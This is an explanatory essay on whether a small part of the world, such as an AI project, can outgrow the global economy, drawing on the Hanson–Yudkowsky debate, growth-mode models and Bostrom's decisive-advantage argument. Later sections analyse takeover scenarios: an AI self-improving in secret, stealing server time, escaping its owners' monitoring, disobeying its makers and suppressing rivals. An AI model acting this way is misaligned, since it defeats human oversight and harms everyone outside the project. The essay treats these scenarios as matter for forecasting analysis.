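# Can a small region grow faster than the whole world? Local and global growth in the historical record

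## What is claimed, and the arithmetic behind it

World product is the total economic output of all countries in a year. The countries, cities and firms that produce it grow at very different rates, and occasionally one grows much faster than the rest. How far such a lead can go is disputed. Some economists and forecasters think that lasting growth happens across the world as a whole. Others think that a small part of the world, in particular a laboratory or country with advanced artificial intelligence, could keep growing faster than the rest until it accounted for most of world product.

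Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, holds the first view. He stated it in *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira* (July 2024), a two-hour debate about the dangers of AI on Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates. Hanson said that small parts of the world "find it hard to grow much faster than the world." He granted that some places had done so for a time, but said that the longest sustained exponential growth had been that of the entire world. Smaller parts, such as civilisations and species, had "briefer periods of acceleration, but then they decline." He concluded that "the safest thing to predict" was that the whole world might find a way to speed up together.

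That passage contains three claims:

- Parts of the world rarely outpace it for long.
- The longest sustained exponential growth belongs to the whole.
- The safest forecast for the next acceleration is therefore a worldwide one.

A critic can accept all of Hanson's history and still reject his forecast, because the forecast also assumes that whatever held parts of the world back in the past will do so next time. Shapira, for one, objects that the growing "world" never included the other apes. Hanson himself offers the forecast as a default, not a law. In an earlier post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he described past jumps in growth as giving a "useful if weak" prior, a starting estimate that better evidence could overturn.

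The disagreement goes back to late 2008, when Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a series of blog posts about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) consists mostly of these posts; "foom" is their word for the sudden rise. Hanson's opening example was an imaginary company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better tools, and reveals itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky commented that the subject should properly be called "Local vs. Global Takeoff". A local takeoff is a rapid gain in AI capability that stays within one project, firm or country.

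### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a year. Growth is exponential when that percentage stays constant, and the doubling time is then constant too. The arithmetic is simplest with continuous rates, which treat growth as happening at every instant instead of once at the end of the year. At a continuous rate g, a quantity multiplies by e^(gt) over t years and doubles in ln(2)/g years, or about 0.693/g. The doubling time is about 23 years at 3% a year and about ten years at 7%.

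In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson writes that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and that, after the Industrial Revolution, it approaches a new steady doubling time of about 15 years. Converted to annual rates, these are roughly 0.08% and 4.6%. Hanson calls each long period of roughly steady growth in world output a growth mode.

Between the two modes, the economy grew superexponentially, meaning that its percentage growth rate rose and its doubling times shortened. A quantity growing this way might double in sixteen years, then in eight, then in four. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) attributes the superexponential growth of the past to increasing returns, where doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output. It defines "explosive" growth as growth ten times faster than today's. If today's rate is 3%, an explosive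 economy would double in a little over two years.

### Somebody is always ahead

A part, or region, can be any portion of a larger whole whose growth one wants to compare with the rest: a country, a city, a firm, a civilisation, a species. Its share is its output (or population) divided by the world total. If s is the share, the growth rate of the whole is

g_world = s × g_part + (1 − s) × g_rest

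which is an average of the two rates, with the shares as weights. The same holds for two hundred countries as for two parts. Statisticians at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) build their regional and world figures in just this way. According to the notes to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO)*, they weight each country by its share of output, after correcting for differences in price levels, and let the weights change over time.

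The IMF's October 2026 forecasts illustrate the average. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives 2026 growth as 3.1% for the world, 2.1% for the advanced economies and 3.7% for emerging and developing ones. The three figures are consistent if the advanced economies make up about three-eighths of the total.

Unless every part grows at the same rate, some part is therefore always growing faster than the world. India is a current example. Emirates 24/7's *IMF upgrades global growth outlook as AI boom offsets energy shock* (2026) puts its growth at 7.0%. Dividing the world into smaller parts also reveals more extreme growth rates, because a continent's average hides extremes that would show up in a list of ten thousand firms. So finding a region that outpaces the world does not refute Hanson. The relevant questions are how long the region's lead lasts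 and how it ends.

### Three kinds of decline

"Then they decline" can mean three different things, and the same IMF forecasts happen to supply an example of each.

A part's output can fall in absolute terms. Saudi Arabia's is forecast to shrink by 3.3% in Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). A part can also lose share while its output rises. The United States is growing at a steady 2.3%, but its share is falling because the world is growing at 3.1%. Or a part can simply grow more slowly than before. China's forecast growth drops from 5.0% in 2025 to 4.5% in 2026, but its share keeps rising because 4.5% is still well above the world average.

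A region can lose share of the world total without shrinking, and this happens often enough to cause confusion. A historian who describes the decline of a great trading city may mean a century in which the city kept growing but its rivals grew faster. Loss of share is what matters for whether a part can outgrow the world (grow faster than the rest for long enough to make up most of the total), so a part can miss its chance to do so without ever shrinking. If its growth slows, its share still rises as long as it grows faster than the rest.

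### How long it takes to outgrow the world

Suppose that a part starts with output P and grows at the rate g_part, while the rest of the world starts with output R and grows at g_rest. After t years their outputs are P × e^(g_part × t) and R × e^(g_rest × t). Divide one by the other, and the ratio of part to rest has multiplied by e^((g_part − g_rest)t). That ratio is the same thing as s/(1 − s), the share turned into odds in the bookmaker's sense: a share of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and a share of one half is even odds. So

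s/(1 − s) at time t = s/(1 − s) at the start × e^((g_part − g_rest)t)

For a region to go from 1% to half of the world, the odds have to multiply by 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the time required is 4.6 divided by the gap between the two growth rates.

If a part grows at 7% while the rest grows at 3%, roughly India's present lead over the world average, the gap is 0.04 and the time is 4.6/0.04, or about 115 years. (If the percentages are ordinary year-on-year rates rather than continuous ones, the time is about 121 years.) If the part doubles every year while the rest still grows at 3%, its continuous rate is 0.693, the gap is 0.663, and the time is about seven years.

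| Part's share of the total | Years needed, 7% against 3% | World growth rate at that point | Years needed, doubling yearly against 3% | World growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 3.0% | 0 | 3.7% |
| 10% | 60 | 3.4% | 3.6 | 9.6% |
| 50% | 115 | 5.0% | 6.9 | 36% |
| 90% | 170 | 6.6% | 10.2 | 63% |
| 99% | 230 | 7.0% | 13.9 | 69% |

Half of world output is a natural endpoint. In a passage on the website of the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, Hanson describes the feared outcome as an AI team that becomes "more powerful than the entire rest of the world economy put together", which in terms of output means a share just above one half.

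The starting share has relatively little effect on how long a faster-growing part takes to catch up with the world total. A part that begins with a millionth of the total instead of a hundredth is ten thousand times smaller but takes only three times as long. It needs about 345 years if it grows at 7% a year and the world at 3%, or 21 years if it doubles yearly. Hanson made the general point in 2008 when he tried to reconstruct Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection that, whatever its initial disadvantage, "a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins." Yudkowsky replied with a rather different formulation. Hanson's claim is mathematically correct, provided that the rates hold.

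Most of the dispute is about that proviso. The rest of the world may copy the part's techniques and knowledge, which economists call diffusion, and this raises g_rest. Or the part may have been going through catch-up growth, the fast growth of a poorer economy that adopts techniques already in use elsewhere, in which case g_part falls as fewer techniques remain to adopt. The formula still holds when growth rates change if the gap is averaged over the period, and it shows how little an ordinary boom achieves. A lead of four percentage points for thirty years takes a part from 1% of the world to a little over 3%. If it then trails by four points for thirty years, it is back at 1%.

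In both cases, the part and the rest each grow at a constant rate, but the columns for the world growth rate show the total accelerating. This happens because the faster part makes up more and more of the total, so world product grows superexponentially for as long as the changeover lasts. Worldwide acceleration and local takeoff can therefore look identical in the aggregate. World growth of 30% a year could mean that every country was growing at 30%, which is the kind of future Hanson thinks safest to predict. It could also mean that one part, with two-fifths of world output, was doubling every year while the rest grew at 3%. An observer could tell which was happening only by looking at the shares.

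### Where the winners go

A part with share s of the world grows faster than the world average by (1 − s) × (g_part − g_rest), which is smaller than its lead over the rest. If the part outgrows the rest indefinitely, its share approaches one and its lead over the average shrinks toward zero. For example, if the part grows at 7% and the rest at 3%, the part is two percentage points ahead of the average when it makes up half the world, and 0.04 points ahead when it makes up 99%.

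This makes the historical record harder to read than it looks. Parts that lost their lead stay on the list of regions, but any part that succeeded completely drops off because people start to call it the world. The posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky contain several possible examples of complete success. Hanson cited humans displacing chimps, farmers displacing hunters and industry displacing farming as precedents for a small part of an old growth mode taking over most of the world through a head start on a new one. Yudkowsky's more extreme example is the first molecule that copied itself. Nobody thinks of it as a region that did well, because all the actors of the modern world descend from it.

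So a survey of civilisations and regions will consist of booms that ended and booms still in progress. "They speed up for a time and then decline" would fairly describe the completed ones even if a few others had grown to make up most of the world. Hanson's claim about the longest sustained growth has a similar weakness. If some part had grown faster than the rest for long enough, its growth would by now be the growth of the whole, and would count as evidence for his claim.

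This selection effect probably matters little for civilisations in the farming era, because growth was so slow. If the world was doubling every 900 years and a region doubled every 450, the region would have needed about 6,000 years to go from 1% of the total to half, which is most of the era. Even a lead of half a percentage point a year, which was enormous for the time, would have had to last about nine centuries. Few regions can therefore have left the list by outgrowing the world, and the declines on it are real events rather than a result of which cases survived to be listed. But the same slowness makes these cases less informative about AI. A region with a small lead and only a few centuries to use it would not have outgrown the world even if nothing had stood in its way, so its failure is weak evidence about a part of the economy that doubles every year and needs only seven years to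 go from 1% to half.

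## The view that lasting growth belongs to the whole world

Hanson thinks it was no accident that each of these regions lost its lead. His explanation starts with innovation, which he said in the 2024 debate with Shapira had driven growth in every era so far. He described innovation as a combination of invention and diffusion, and said that diffusion typically matters more. For example, a better plough used in only one valley raises only that valley's output. If ten thousand valleys copy it, the inventors gain no more than before, but the rest of the world gains a great deal and the inventors' lead disappears.

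Hanson gives the fullest account of the rest of his argument in Richard Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023). He argues that most innovations are small. The speed and energy efficiency of locomotives, for example, rose fairly steadily over time, with an occasional jump. The steady rise is the sum of many minor improvements, and a jump means that one or two large ones arrived together. He explains the pattern with an idea from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who pictured knowledge as a hierarchy running from the abstract to the specific. Thermodynamics applies to every engine, but the layout of the pipes in a coal plant applies only to that plant, and most useful knowledge is specific in this way. General insights are worth more, but they are rare, and often people can't use them until they have the necessary specific knowledge. The ancient Greeks knew that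 steam exerts a force, but they lacked nearly everything else needed for a steam engine. A single firm is therefore unlikely to make one discovery that puts it far ahead of everyone else.

He adds that the parts of an economy depend on one another. People improve software partly with other software, but also with better warehouses, hardware and trained staff from other parts of the economy. As he puts it, "We're just trying to use everything to improve everything." A part that grows faster than the rest will therefore soon have to wait for its suppliers to improve.

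Investors put money wherever improvement is cheapest, until the returns fall to what other projects offer. Hanson says that a marginal dollar earns about the same return everywhere, after allowing for risk. This is why a fund that bought shares only in the cleverest companies would not beat the market. Some cities and firms grow faster than others, but none comes to dominate the world.

Equal returns at the margin do not imply equal growth, which weakens the investment argument. Investment in the place with the best opportunity makes that place bigger, and it stops only when returns there diminish. The argument therefore limits how far one part of the world can get ahead only if returns diminish while that part is still small. Hanson thinks they do. He argues, for example, that doubling the number of researchers would not necessarily double economic growth, so making the same researchers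 think twice as fast would not necessarily double it either.

### A model of two million years of output

The statistical half of the case comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), a working paper he revised several times up to the end of 2000. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, he was the first to study economic output over such a long span. Earlier writers had used population.

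Nobody recorded world product in 5000 BC, so the economic historian Brad De Long reconstructed the series from population estimates. Population is a fair guide to output when people live near subsistence, because they all consume about the same amount. De Long adjusted for differences in output per person by assuming a simple linear relation between it and population growth. Hanson used De Long's figures but replaced those before 10,000 BC with two newer estimates, of about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. The whole series has 54 points, and those two cover nearly all of the hunting era. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor".

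He first fitted a sum of exponentials,

W(t) = A₁e^(g₁t) + A₂e^(g₂t) + A₃e^(g₃t) + A₄e^(g₄t)

in which each term has its own starting size A and its own constant growth rate g, so that faster terms eventually overtake slower ones. With four terms the average error is 1.8%. The best-fitting hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate rises without limit, has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

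One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponds to nothing obvious in economic history. It seems to be there only because the switch from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum to follow. So Hanson tried a second form, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a = 1, this is the plain sum. If a is very large, C is simply whichever mode is larger, and the switch is abrupt. If a is close to zero, the switch is very slow. The effect is easiest to see in the growth rate, which works out as

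g = w × g_y + (1 − w) × g_x, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

This is the weighted average that gave the world's growth rate from the growth rates of its parts, except that the power a changes the weights. For the switch from hunting to farming, Hanson estimates a at 2.4, so farming had 84% of the weight once it was twice the size of hunting. For industry he estimates a at 0.094, so even an industrial mode a thousand times larger than farming would have only about two-thirds of the weight. Hanson thinks farmers replaced hunters because they competed with them for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other grow.

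| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Doubling time, CES fit | When it became the largest term (sum; CES) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size, for comparison | 34 million years | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4700 BC; 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | not in this fit | 1730 |
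| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 1903; 2020 |

Hanson gives no margins of error for these doubling times. The two fits have the same number of free parameters and almost the same accuracy (1.7% average error for the CES form), so the difference between their doubling times is a rough guide to the uncertainty. They agree on hunting and farming but differ by a factor of more than two on industry, because the CES fit places the present in the middle of a long transition. In his essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson again describes the doubling time as falling slowly towards about six years.

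Hanson also tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict growth in the twentieth century. World product actually grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. The CES model predicted only 22-fold, mostly because it placed the industrial crossover in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years against 6.3), and Hanson concluded that such models predict growth rates better than dates.

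At the 2020 crossover, the CES model gives the farming and industrial rates equal weight and so predicts world growth of about 5.5% a year, a doubling time of twelve and a half years. The IMF's forecast of 3.1% for 2026 corresponds to a doubling time of nearly 23 years. One year proves little, but that is slower than even the mode with a fifteen-year doubling time, and Hanson's preferred version of the model predicted that growth would still be speeding up.

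### The step to the next mode

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by treating past transitions as draws from a single distribution. In the CES fit, growth sped up about 150-fold between animal brains and hunting, 250-fold between hunting and farming, and 145-fold between farming and industry. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks for the next mode. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

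This estimate is less precise than it looks, because it rests on only three data points, one of which compares animal skulls with human output. The other fit gives doubling times of about 0.05 (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The difference comes almost entirely from the unexplained 58-year term. If that term was a real growth mode, the last two accelerations were modest and the next might be too.

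To date the next transition, Hanson asks how much world product grew while each earlier mode was dominant. Hunting and farming each multiplied it by a few hundred. Industry has already multiplied it by more than that, so by this measure the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996, both before he revised the paper. If the industrial mode instead lasts for as many doublings as the growth of animal brain size did, the date is 2072. Counting the doublings differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

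In his worked example, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first noticeably affects growth in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before. That sounds like the sudden rise that Yudkowsky fears, but the forecast is for the economy as a whole, and the equations contain no firms or countries.

Hanson's forecasts changed considerably between versions. In June 1998, in the mailing-list message *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps within the next fifty years. In an article of the same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he said that historical trends pointed to a transition in roughly another century and a half. He based that article's analysis on the supply of and demand for investment capital. In the slow mode, people's impatience limits the rate of return, and in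 the fast mode, the world's wealth limits how much there is to invest. In the abstract of the December 2000 version of the growth-mode paper, he wrote that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days. *Testing My Growth Model* gives a doubling time of a month or less, with the change itself taking under five years.

### How much the first movers gained

This model is an odd basis for arguing that parts cannot outgrow the whole, because each new term is a part that does so. Hanson acknowledges that many economic processes grow faster than the economy around them. He says almost all slow down as the economy's size limits them, but very rarely one "reforms the economy so fundamentally" that the whole economy's growth speeds up to match. He therefore accepts that a new kind of activity can outgrow the world, but denies that one place or firm is likely to keep that activity to itself. The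 evidence for this is who gained from earlier transitions.

He reviewed that evidence in a June 2008 blog post, *History of Transition Inequality*. The early transitions were extremely unequal. He claims that a lineage of multicellular organisms, probably a tiny one, came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, though a reader commented that they dominate only the part of life that people find interesting. At a few points in human prehistory, at most a few thousand individuals gave rise to everyone who came after them. Later waves of people leaving Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones.

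He thought the transition to farming was gentler. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers seemed to account for about 20–50% of the population afterward. The rest descended from locals who had learned the newcomers' techniques fast enough to survive.

Ancient DNA suggests that estimate is too low for Europe. In 2008 geneticists still had to infer prehistoric migrations largely from the DNA of living people. They have since sequenced DNA from hundreds of early farmers and the hunter-gatherers who preceded them. Haak and colleagues, writing in Nature in 2015, found that the first farmers of Germany, Hungary and Spain were closely related to one another and quite distinct from the local hunter-gatherers. Most of the farmers' ancestry came from Anatolia. Brace and colleagues reported in 2019 that farmers from the continent brought agriculture to Britain and absorbed very little additional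 local ancestry, so the replacement there was nearly complete. On the continent, hunter-gatherer ancestry recovered somewhat over the following millennia. But in the centuries after farming arrived, the newcomers' contribution across much of Europe was well above Hanson's upper figure.

His range fits present-day northern Europeans better, but because of a later migration, not because locals took up farming. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea moved into Europe and diluted the early farmers' contribution to its ancestry. Haak and colleagues traced about three-quarters of the ancestry of one group in Germany to these herders. The herders displaced much of a farming population without having invented a growth mode, so a large displacement is not a reliable sign that the newcomers reached a new mode first.

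Hanson's ordering of his cases still holds despite this. Modern humans replaced their rivals almost everywhere, and people outside Africa have only a few per cent Neanderthal ancestry. Farming began independently in several regions, so no single group of farmers spread across the whole world. But the difference between the two transitions is smaller than he supposed, and Europe is now a poor example of local people surviving by taking up farming.

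For industry, Hanson puts Western Europe's share of world population at about 18% in 1500 and about 4% today. He doubts that more than half of the people now alive descend from the Western Europeans of 1500. He concludes that the first region to industrialise has "gained less than a relative factor of 2.5" in descendants.

That calculation is slightly off. Going from 18% to 50% is a factor of 2.8, which measures the gain against the world average, including the Europeans themselves. Measured against everybody else, using the ratio of odds, the factor is about 4.6, equivalent to growing 0.3 percentage points a year faster for five centuries. The 18% also looks high. Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), a standard collection of historical estimates, puts Western Europe at about 13% of world population in 1500, which would raise the factor of 2.8 to 3.8. The ceiling of one half is a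 guess, and it depends on how one counts people with one European ancestor among thousands.

None of these corrections makes the gain resemble what the first humans achieved. The choice of measure matters more. Hanson counts descendants and mentions only briefly that Western Europe gained more in output, though the difference is large. On Maddison's estimates, Western Europe together with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand went from under a fifth of world output in 1500 to more than half in 1950, before falling back below half. Industrial growth did spread, but for several decades one group of related countries produced most of the world's output. Output is also the better measure for AI, since a firm could dominate the economy without having any descendants.

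### Why the gains might keep shrinking

The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson offered three reasons for the trend. For the first, he supposed that first movers keep their lead for some fixed fraction of a doubling time before others find similar innovations. With 25-year generations, one doubling took about 9,000 generations in the hunting era, 36 under farming, and less than one under industry. The first humans therefore had thousands more generations in which to outbreed their rivals than the first industrialists did.

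His second reason is that people have become better at sharing information. If lineages cannot learn from each other, a useful trait spreads only when the lineage that has it displaces the others, but lineages that can copy the trait can survive. His third reason is that it is harder to displace someone you depend on. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, because those economies were already closely tied together. Western Europe as a whole gained much more on outsiders. As these ties spread across the world, Hanson expects small groups to find it increasingly hard to displace others, and he forecasts only "a moderate amount of inequality" in the next transition.

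The first reason may not apply to AI. Hanson concedes that it is sensitive to changes in generation times, and a program can copy itself in minutes. Even if the economy doubled every two weeks, software would have thousands of generations per doubling, as the first humans did. Hanson says the other two reasons rest on "relatively robust trends". Those reasons hold for AI only if outsiders can copy it and its owners still need outsiders. One commenter on the post replied that farming and industry were hard to keep secret, but code can stay on its owner's server.

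Hanson's conclusion has stayed much the same since 2008, but his account of the precedents has changed. In the 2023 interview he says that the innovations behind humans, farming and industry let the whole world economy accelerate, and "didn't allow one tiny part of the world to accelerate". That is defensible for industry, but for humans it contradicts his own 2008 post, in which a few thousand people replaced nearly everyone else. Leaving the people who were replaced out of "the world" would rescue the claim, but that invites the objection Shapira makes about the apes. Hanson was more candid in 2008, when he admitted that small groups had taken over before and relied on a trend towards smaller gains. However, that trend consists of a handful of transitions, for which he measured the gains first in metabolism, then in ancestry, and finally in numbers of descendants.

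## The view that a small part can outgrow the rest

Yudkowsky, Hanson's main opponent, agrees with him that copying has usually eroded the leader's advantage. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks why the leading country is not vastly ahead of the runner-up. If knowledge has increasing returns, so that each discovery makes the next one easier, the country that knows most should also learn fastest, and its lead should keep widening.

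His answer is that knowledge spreads between countries. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%. He attributes the difference to catch-up growth, so he doesn't take it as evidence of diminishing returns for whoever makes the discoveries. Leads do widen when improvements can't spread. Early humans and their ancestors moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because the genes behind their improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

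### An AI that keeps its improvements to itself

Yudkowsky thinks unchanging human brains have also held growth back. People have used the gains from farming, science and computing to improve almost everything except their own brains. They could not enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic algorithms those neurons carry out. An AI could run on more hardware, run faster and rewrite its own software, then use its improved abilities to look for further improvements. In the growth formula, leakage raises g_rest and fixed brains hold down g_part. A self-improving AI whose owners kept its software private would escape both limits.

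How fast it grew would depend on how long each round of reinvestment took. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 immediate ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would likewise improve slowly, but one that could rewrite its code, or buy or steal time on existing servers, could reinvest almost at once. He offers the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about AI.

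Inventors usually do better by selling a discovery than by keeping it private. A novelist, for example, sells a book to hundreds of thousands of readers and buys other people's books with the proceeds. But Yudkowsky argues that a discovery can be too valuable to sell. If its owner could use it to overtake everyone else within seconds, even a billion dollars would be too little.

He describes two extreme outcomes and says that the real one could mix features of both.

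| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different for AIs to trade what they learn | Similar enough to trade code and improvements freely |
| Leading projects | Few, and mostly secretive | Very many, selling most of their innovations |
| Main source of improvement | The AI's changes to itself | The world economy of AIs, and published research |
| Large systems | Stay unified | Split into parts with their own goals |
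| Leads | A week's lead becomes a technological gulf | Followers catch up and leads stay small |

Yudkowsky leans towards the local outcome, mainly because he expects the returns on self-improvement to outweigh the other factors. But he says that Hanson's arguments and the example of open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their authors shared algorithms, persuaded him that the global outcome was "not completely unthinkable".

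Hanson asks why outsiders would not improve just as fast. When he returned to the subject in 2014, he pointed out that the rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can to write better software. If better software makes the next improvement easier, that helps people outside the project too. Secrecy would keep rivals from using the project's improvements, but the project would then lose the revenue from selling them. He also thinks that a broadly capable AI needs thousands of good components, so a small team would have to improve thousands of parts faster than everyone else combined. In the 2024 debate, Shapira argued that engineers might increase machine intelligence very quickly, as they once increased the speed of transport. Hanson replied that making transport twice as good "doesn't make the world economy twice as good."

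If self-improvement helps a project and its rivals equally, they grow at the same rate and the project's share never rises. This is a good objection to the claim that a project level with its rivals could outgrow them. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which rapid self-improvement starts only above some level of ability, and the first project to reach that level is the only one improving rapidly for a while.

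### How long a lead has to last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the length of that interval in *Superintelligence* (2014). He says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is big enough to let it dominate the world. Whether a project gets one depends largely on how long its takeoff lasts and how far behind the next project is. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader finishes its takeoff before the next project starts one. Bostrom thinks a takeoff lasting anywhere from minutes to a few years is more likely than one lasting decades, so a lead of months could be enough. The leader could also use that time to stop its competitors.

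He uses the history of nuclear weapons and rockets to estimate the likely lag between the first project and the second. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, the Soviet Union in August 1949 and China in 1964. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed just under four months later. If AI is similar, the second project will usually be months or years behind. But the United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not come to dominate the Soviet Union.

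The more important quantity is how much the leader grows during the lag. If the runner-up follows the same path after a lag L, and the leader doubles in a time D, the leader will be 2^(L/D) times as large as the runner-up.

| Doubling time | Effect of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 2% larger |
| 1 year | 41% larger |
| 1 month | 64 times as large |
| 2 weeks | about 8,000 times as large |

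To outgrow the rest of the world, a project would have to do more than beat its closest competitor. To go from 1% of world output to half within six months, it would have to double its output about every four weeks, even if output elsewhere didn't grow. If it started at a millionth of world output, it would have to double about every nine days.

Hanson himself forecasts a doubling time of weeks for the next growth mode, although those rates sound absurd for anything economic. He still expects small leads because he assumes that lags shrink in proportion to doubling times. Bostrom measures the lags in his precedents in calendar time. If lags stay at six months while doubling times fall to two weeks, Hanson's forecast implies enormous gaps between leaders and followers. Thieves can copy software in minutes, and rivals with good AI would rediscover things faster, both of which favour Hanson.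 Slow steps such as building data centres favour Bostrom, unless AI speeds those up as well. The bomb and satellite races can't settle this, because the world economy was growing at an ordinary rate during both.

By the same reasoning, a decisive lead does not require a sudden jump. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued this in 2019 in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He was answering people who expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects trading and stealing technology and coalitions forming against the frontrunner. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, more recently applied the argument to the United States and China. In its version, a small lead could grow rapidly once one side has automated AI research, and that side could then interfere with the other's progress.

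Hanson doubts that any project would make a discovery big enough to start such a process alone. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he offers some evidence for his general view that most innovations are small. Judged by how often researchers cite each paper, he says, progress is not lumpy in any academic field. Citations are a rough guide, since they count how often people mention a result and not how much it lets them do. In his 2014 reply to Bostrom, he also drew a comparison with the rise of industry. It took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, but someone in the year 1000 who heard that "industry" was coming might have imagined a single blacksmith forging it and terrorising the town.

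### Who belongs to the growing world

Even a worldwide takeoff could leave most people behind. Yudkowsky points out that AIs could share a better way of thinking with one another but not with humans, whose brains have no port for loading it. He compares humanity to a country that can stay poor indefinitely because its laws keep out foreign investment.

Shapira develops this idea in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, an analysis written after the 2024 debate. He objects that only the human part of Hanson's world has been growing together. Other apes have been losing their habitat, and hunting and habitat loss had wiped out the Tasmanian tiger by 1936. Shapira expects Hanson to answer that the growing world includes only those who can copy innovations quickly enough. He thinks this answer overlooks that people grow together because they have something to offer one another and care about one another's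 welfare. In his view, being able to copy helps people only if it keeps their work worth paying for.

Hanson had already granted part of this in the debate. A million years ago, he said, humans began to double every quarter of a million years, and an observer who tracked only mammals as a whole might have missed it. Humans were outgrowing the rest, though very slowly. He thinks the difference today is that people monitor the world and can coordinate against threats, which other species could not do. He would watch how fast AI takes over jobs, and he expects an acceleration to take about five years. Shapira replies that a tiger who noticed the Industrial Revolution would have had decades to react, but tigers would have needed hundreds of thousands of years to adapt by natural selection. Monitoring helps only if people can also act in time on what they see.

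Shapira also objects that Hanson's emphasis on diffusion implies extremely fast growth for a single large AI, since an improvement would spread inside it in under a millisecond. This argument works for the AI Shapira describes, which already has more computing power than all of humanity. A small AI might spread ideas internally just as fast, but it would have only its own ideas to spread, far fewer than the rest of the world has. Hanson made a related objection in the comments on an earlier post by Shapira, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He wrote that an AI is much smarter than all the others only after it has outgrown them, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

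Shapira's other example is the horse. He accepts that an economy grows together with its inputs, but says the list of inputs can change. Horses once shared in economic growth because people needed them for transport. They stopped sharing in it when people no longer needed them, and the same could happen to human workers.

That would be terrible for people, but it would not make Hanson wrong about local growth. Thousands of competing AI firms could stop employing humans without any one of them outgrowing the others. According to *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson himself predicts that artificial life will one day conquer the earth and that its values will differ from ours. He disputes that a single system would do this alone. He advises keeping people and AIs under the same legal and financial systems, so that the AIs have less reason to break with us.

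He supports this with a comparison to companies. In the debate, he said that firms are already superintelligent in an important sense, because they far outclass any individual at things like marketing and product design, and that people can live among them because the firms compete. Hanson and Hanania (2023), in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, add that firms improve only slowly. Shapira answers that companies are only mildly superintelligent, since they depend on their employees' brains. This is a fair answer, and it limits what we can learn about growth from firms. Yudkowsky also expects organisations made of unchanging human brains to improve slowly, so the slow improvement of firms doesn't favour either his view or Hanson's.

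### A low starting probability

Hanson also thinks that a small venture overtaking the world is improbable before anyone looks at the details, because nothing like it has happened in recent history. Shapira rejects this reasoning in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He says that to predict what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York, you would study the bomb, not the history of economic growth. Hanson replied that Shapira offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve.

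In the 2024 debate he gave the argument as a list of seven conditions for disaster:

- A weak AI improves itself by many orders of magnitude.
- Its owners fail to monitor and stop it.
- It improves across a broad range of tasks.
- It has goals and acts on them.
- It does not obey its makers.
- Its values differ from theirs.
- No other AI notices and opposes its bid for power.

If each condition has a 50% chance and they are independent, the probability of all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. Shapira objected that you can make almost any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. The steps also depend on one another. An AI that had improved a millionfold and had hostile goals would probably have got past its monitors too. Hanson accepted that this was possible, but asked Shapira to name the underlying event that would make all seven conditions true.

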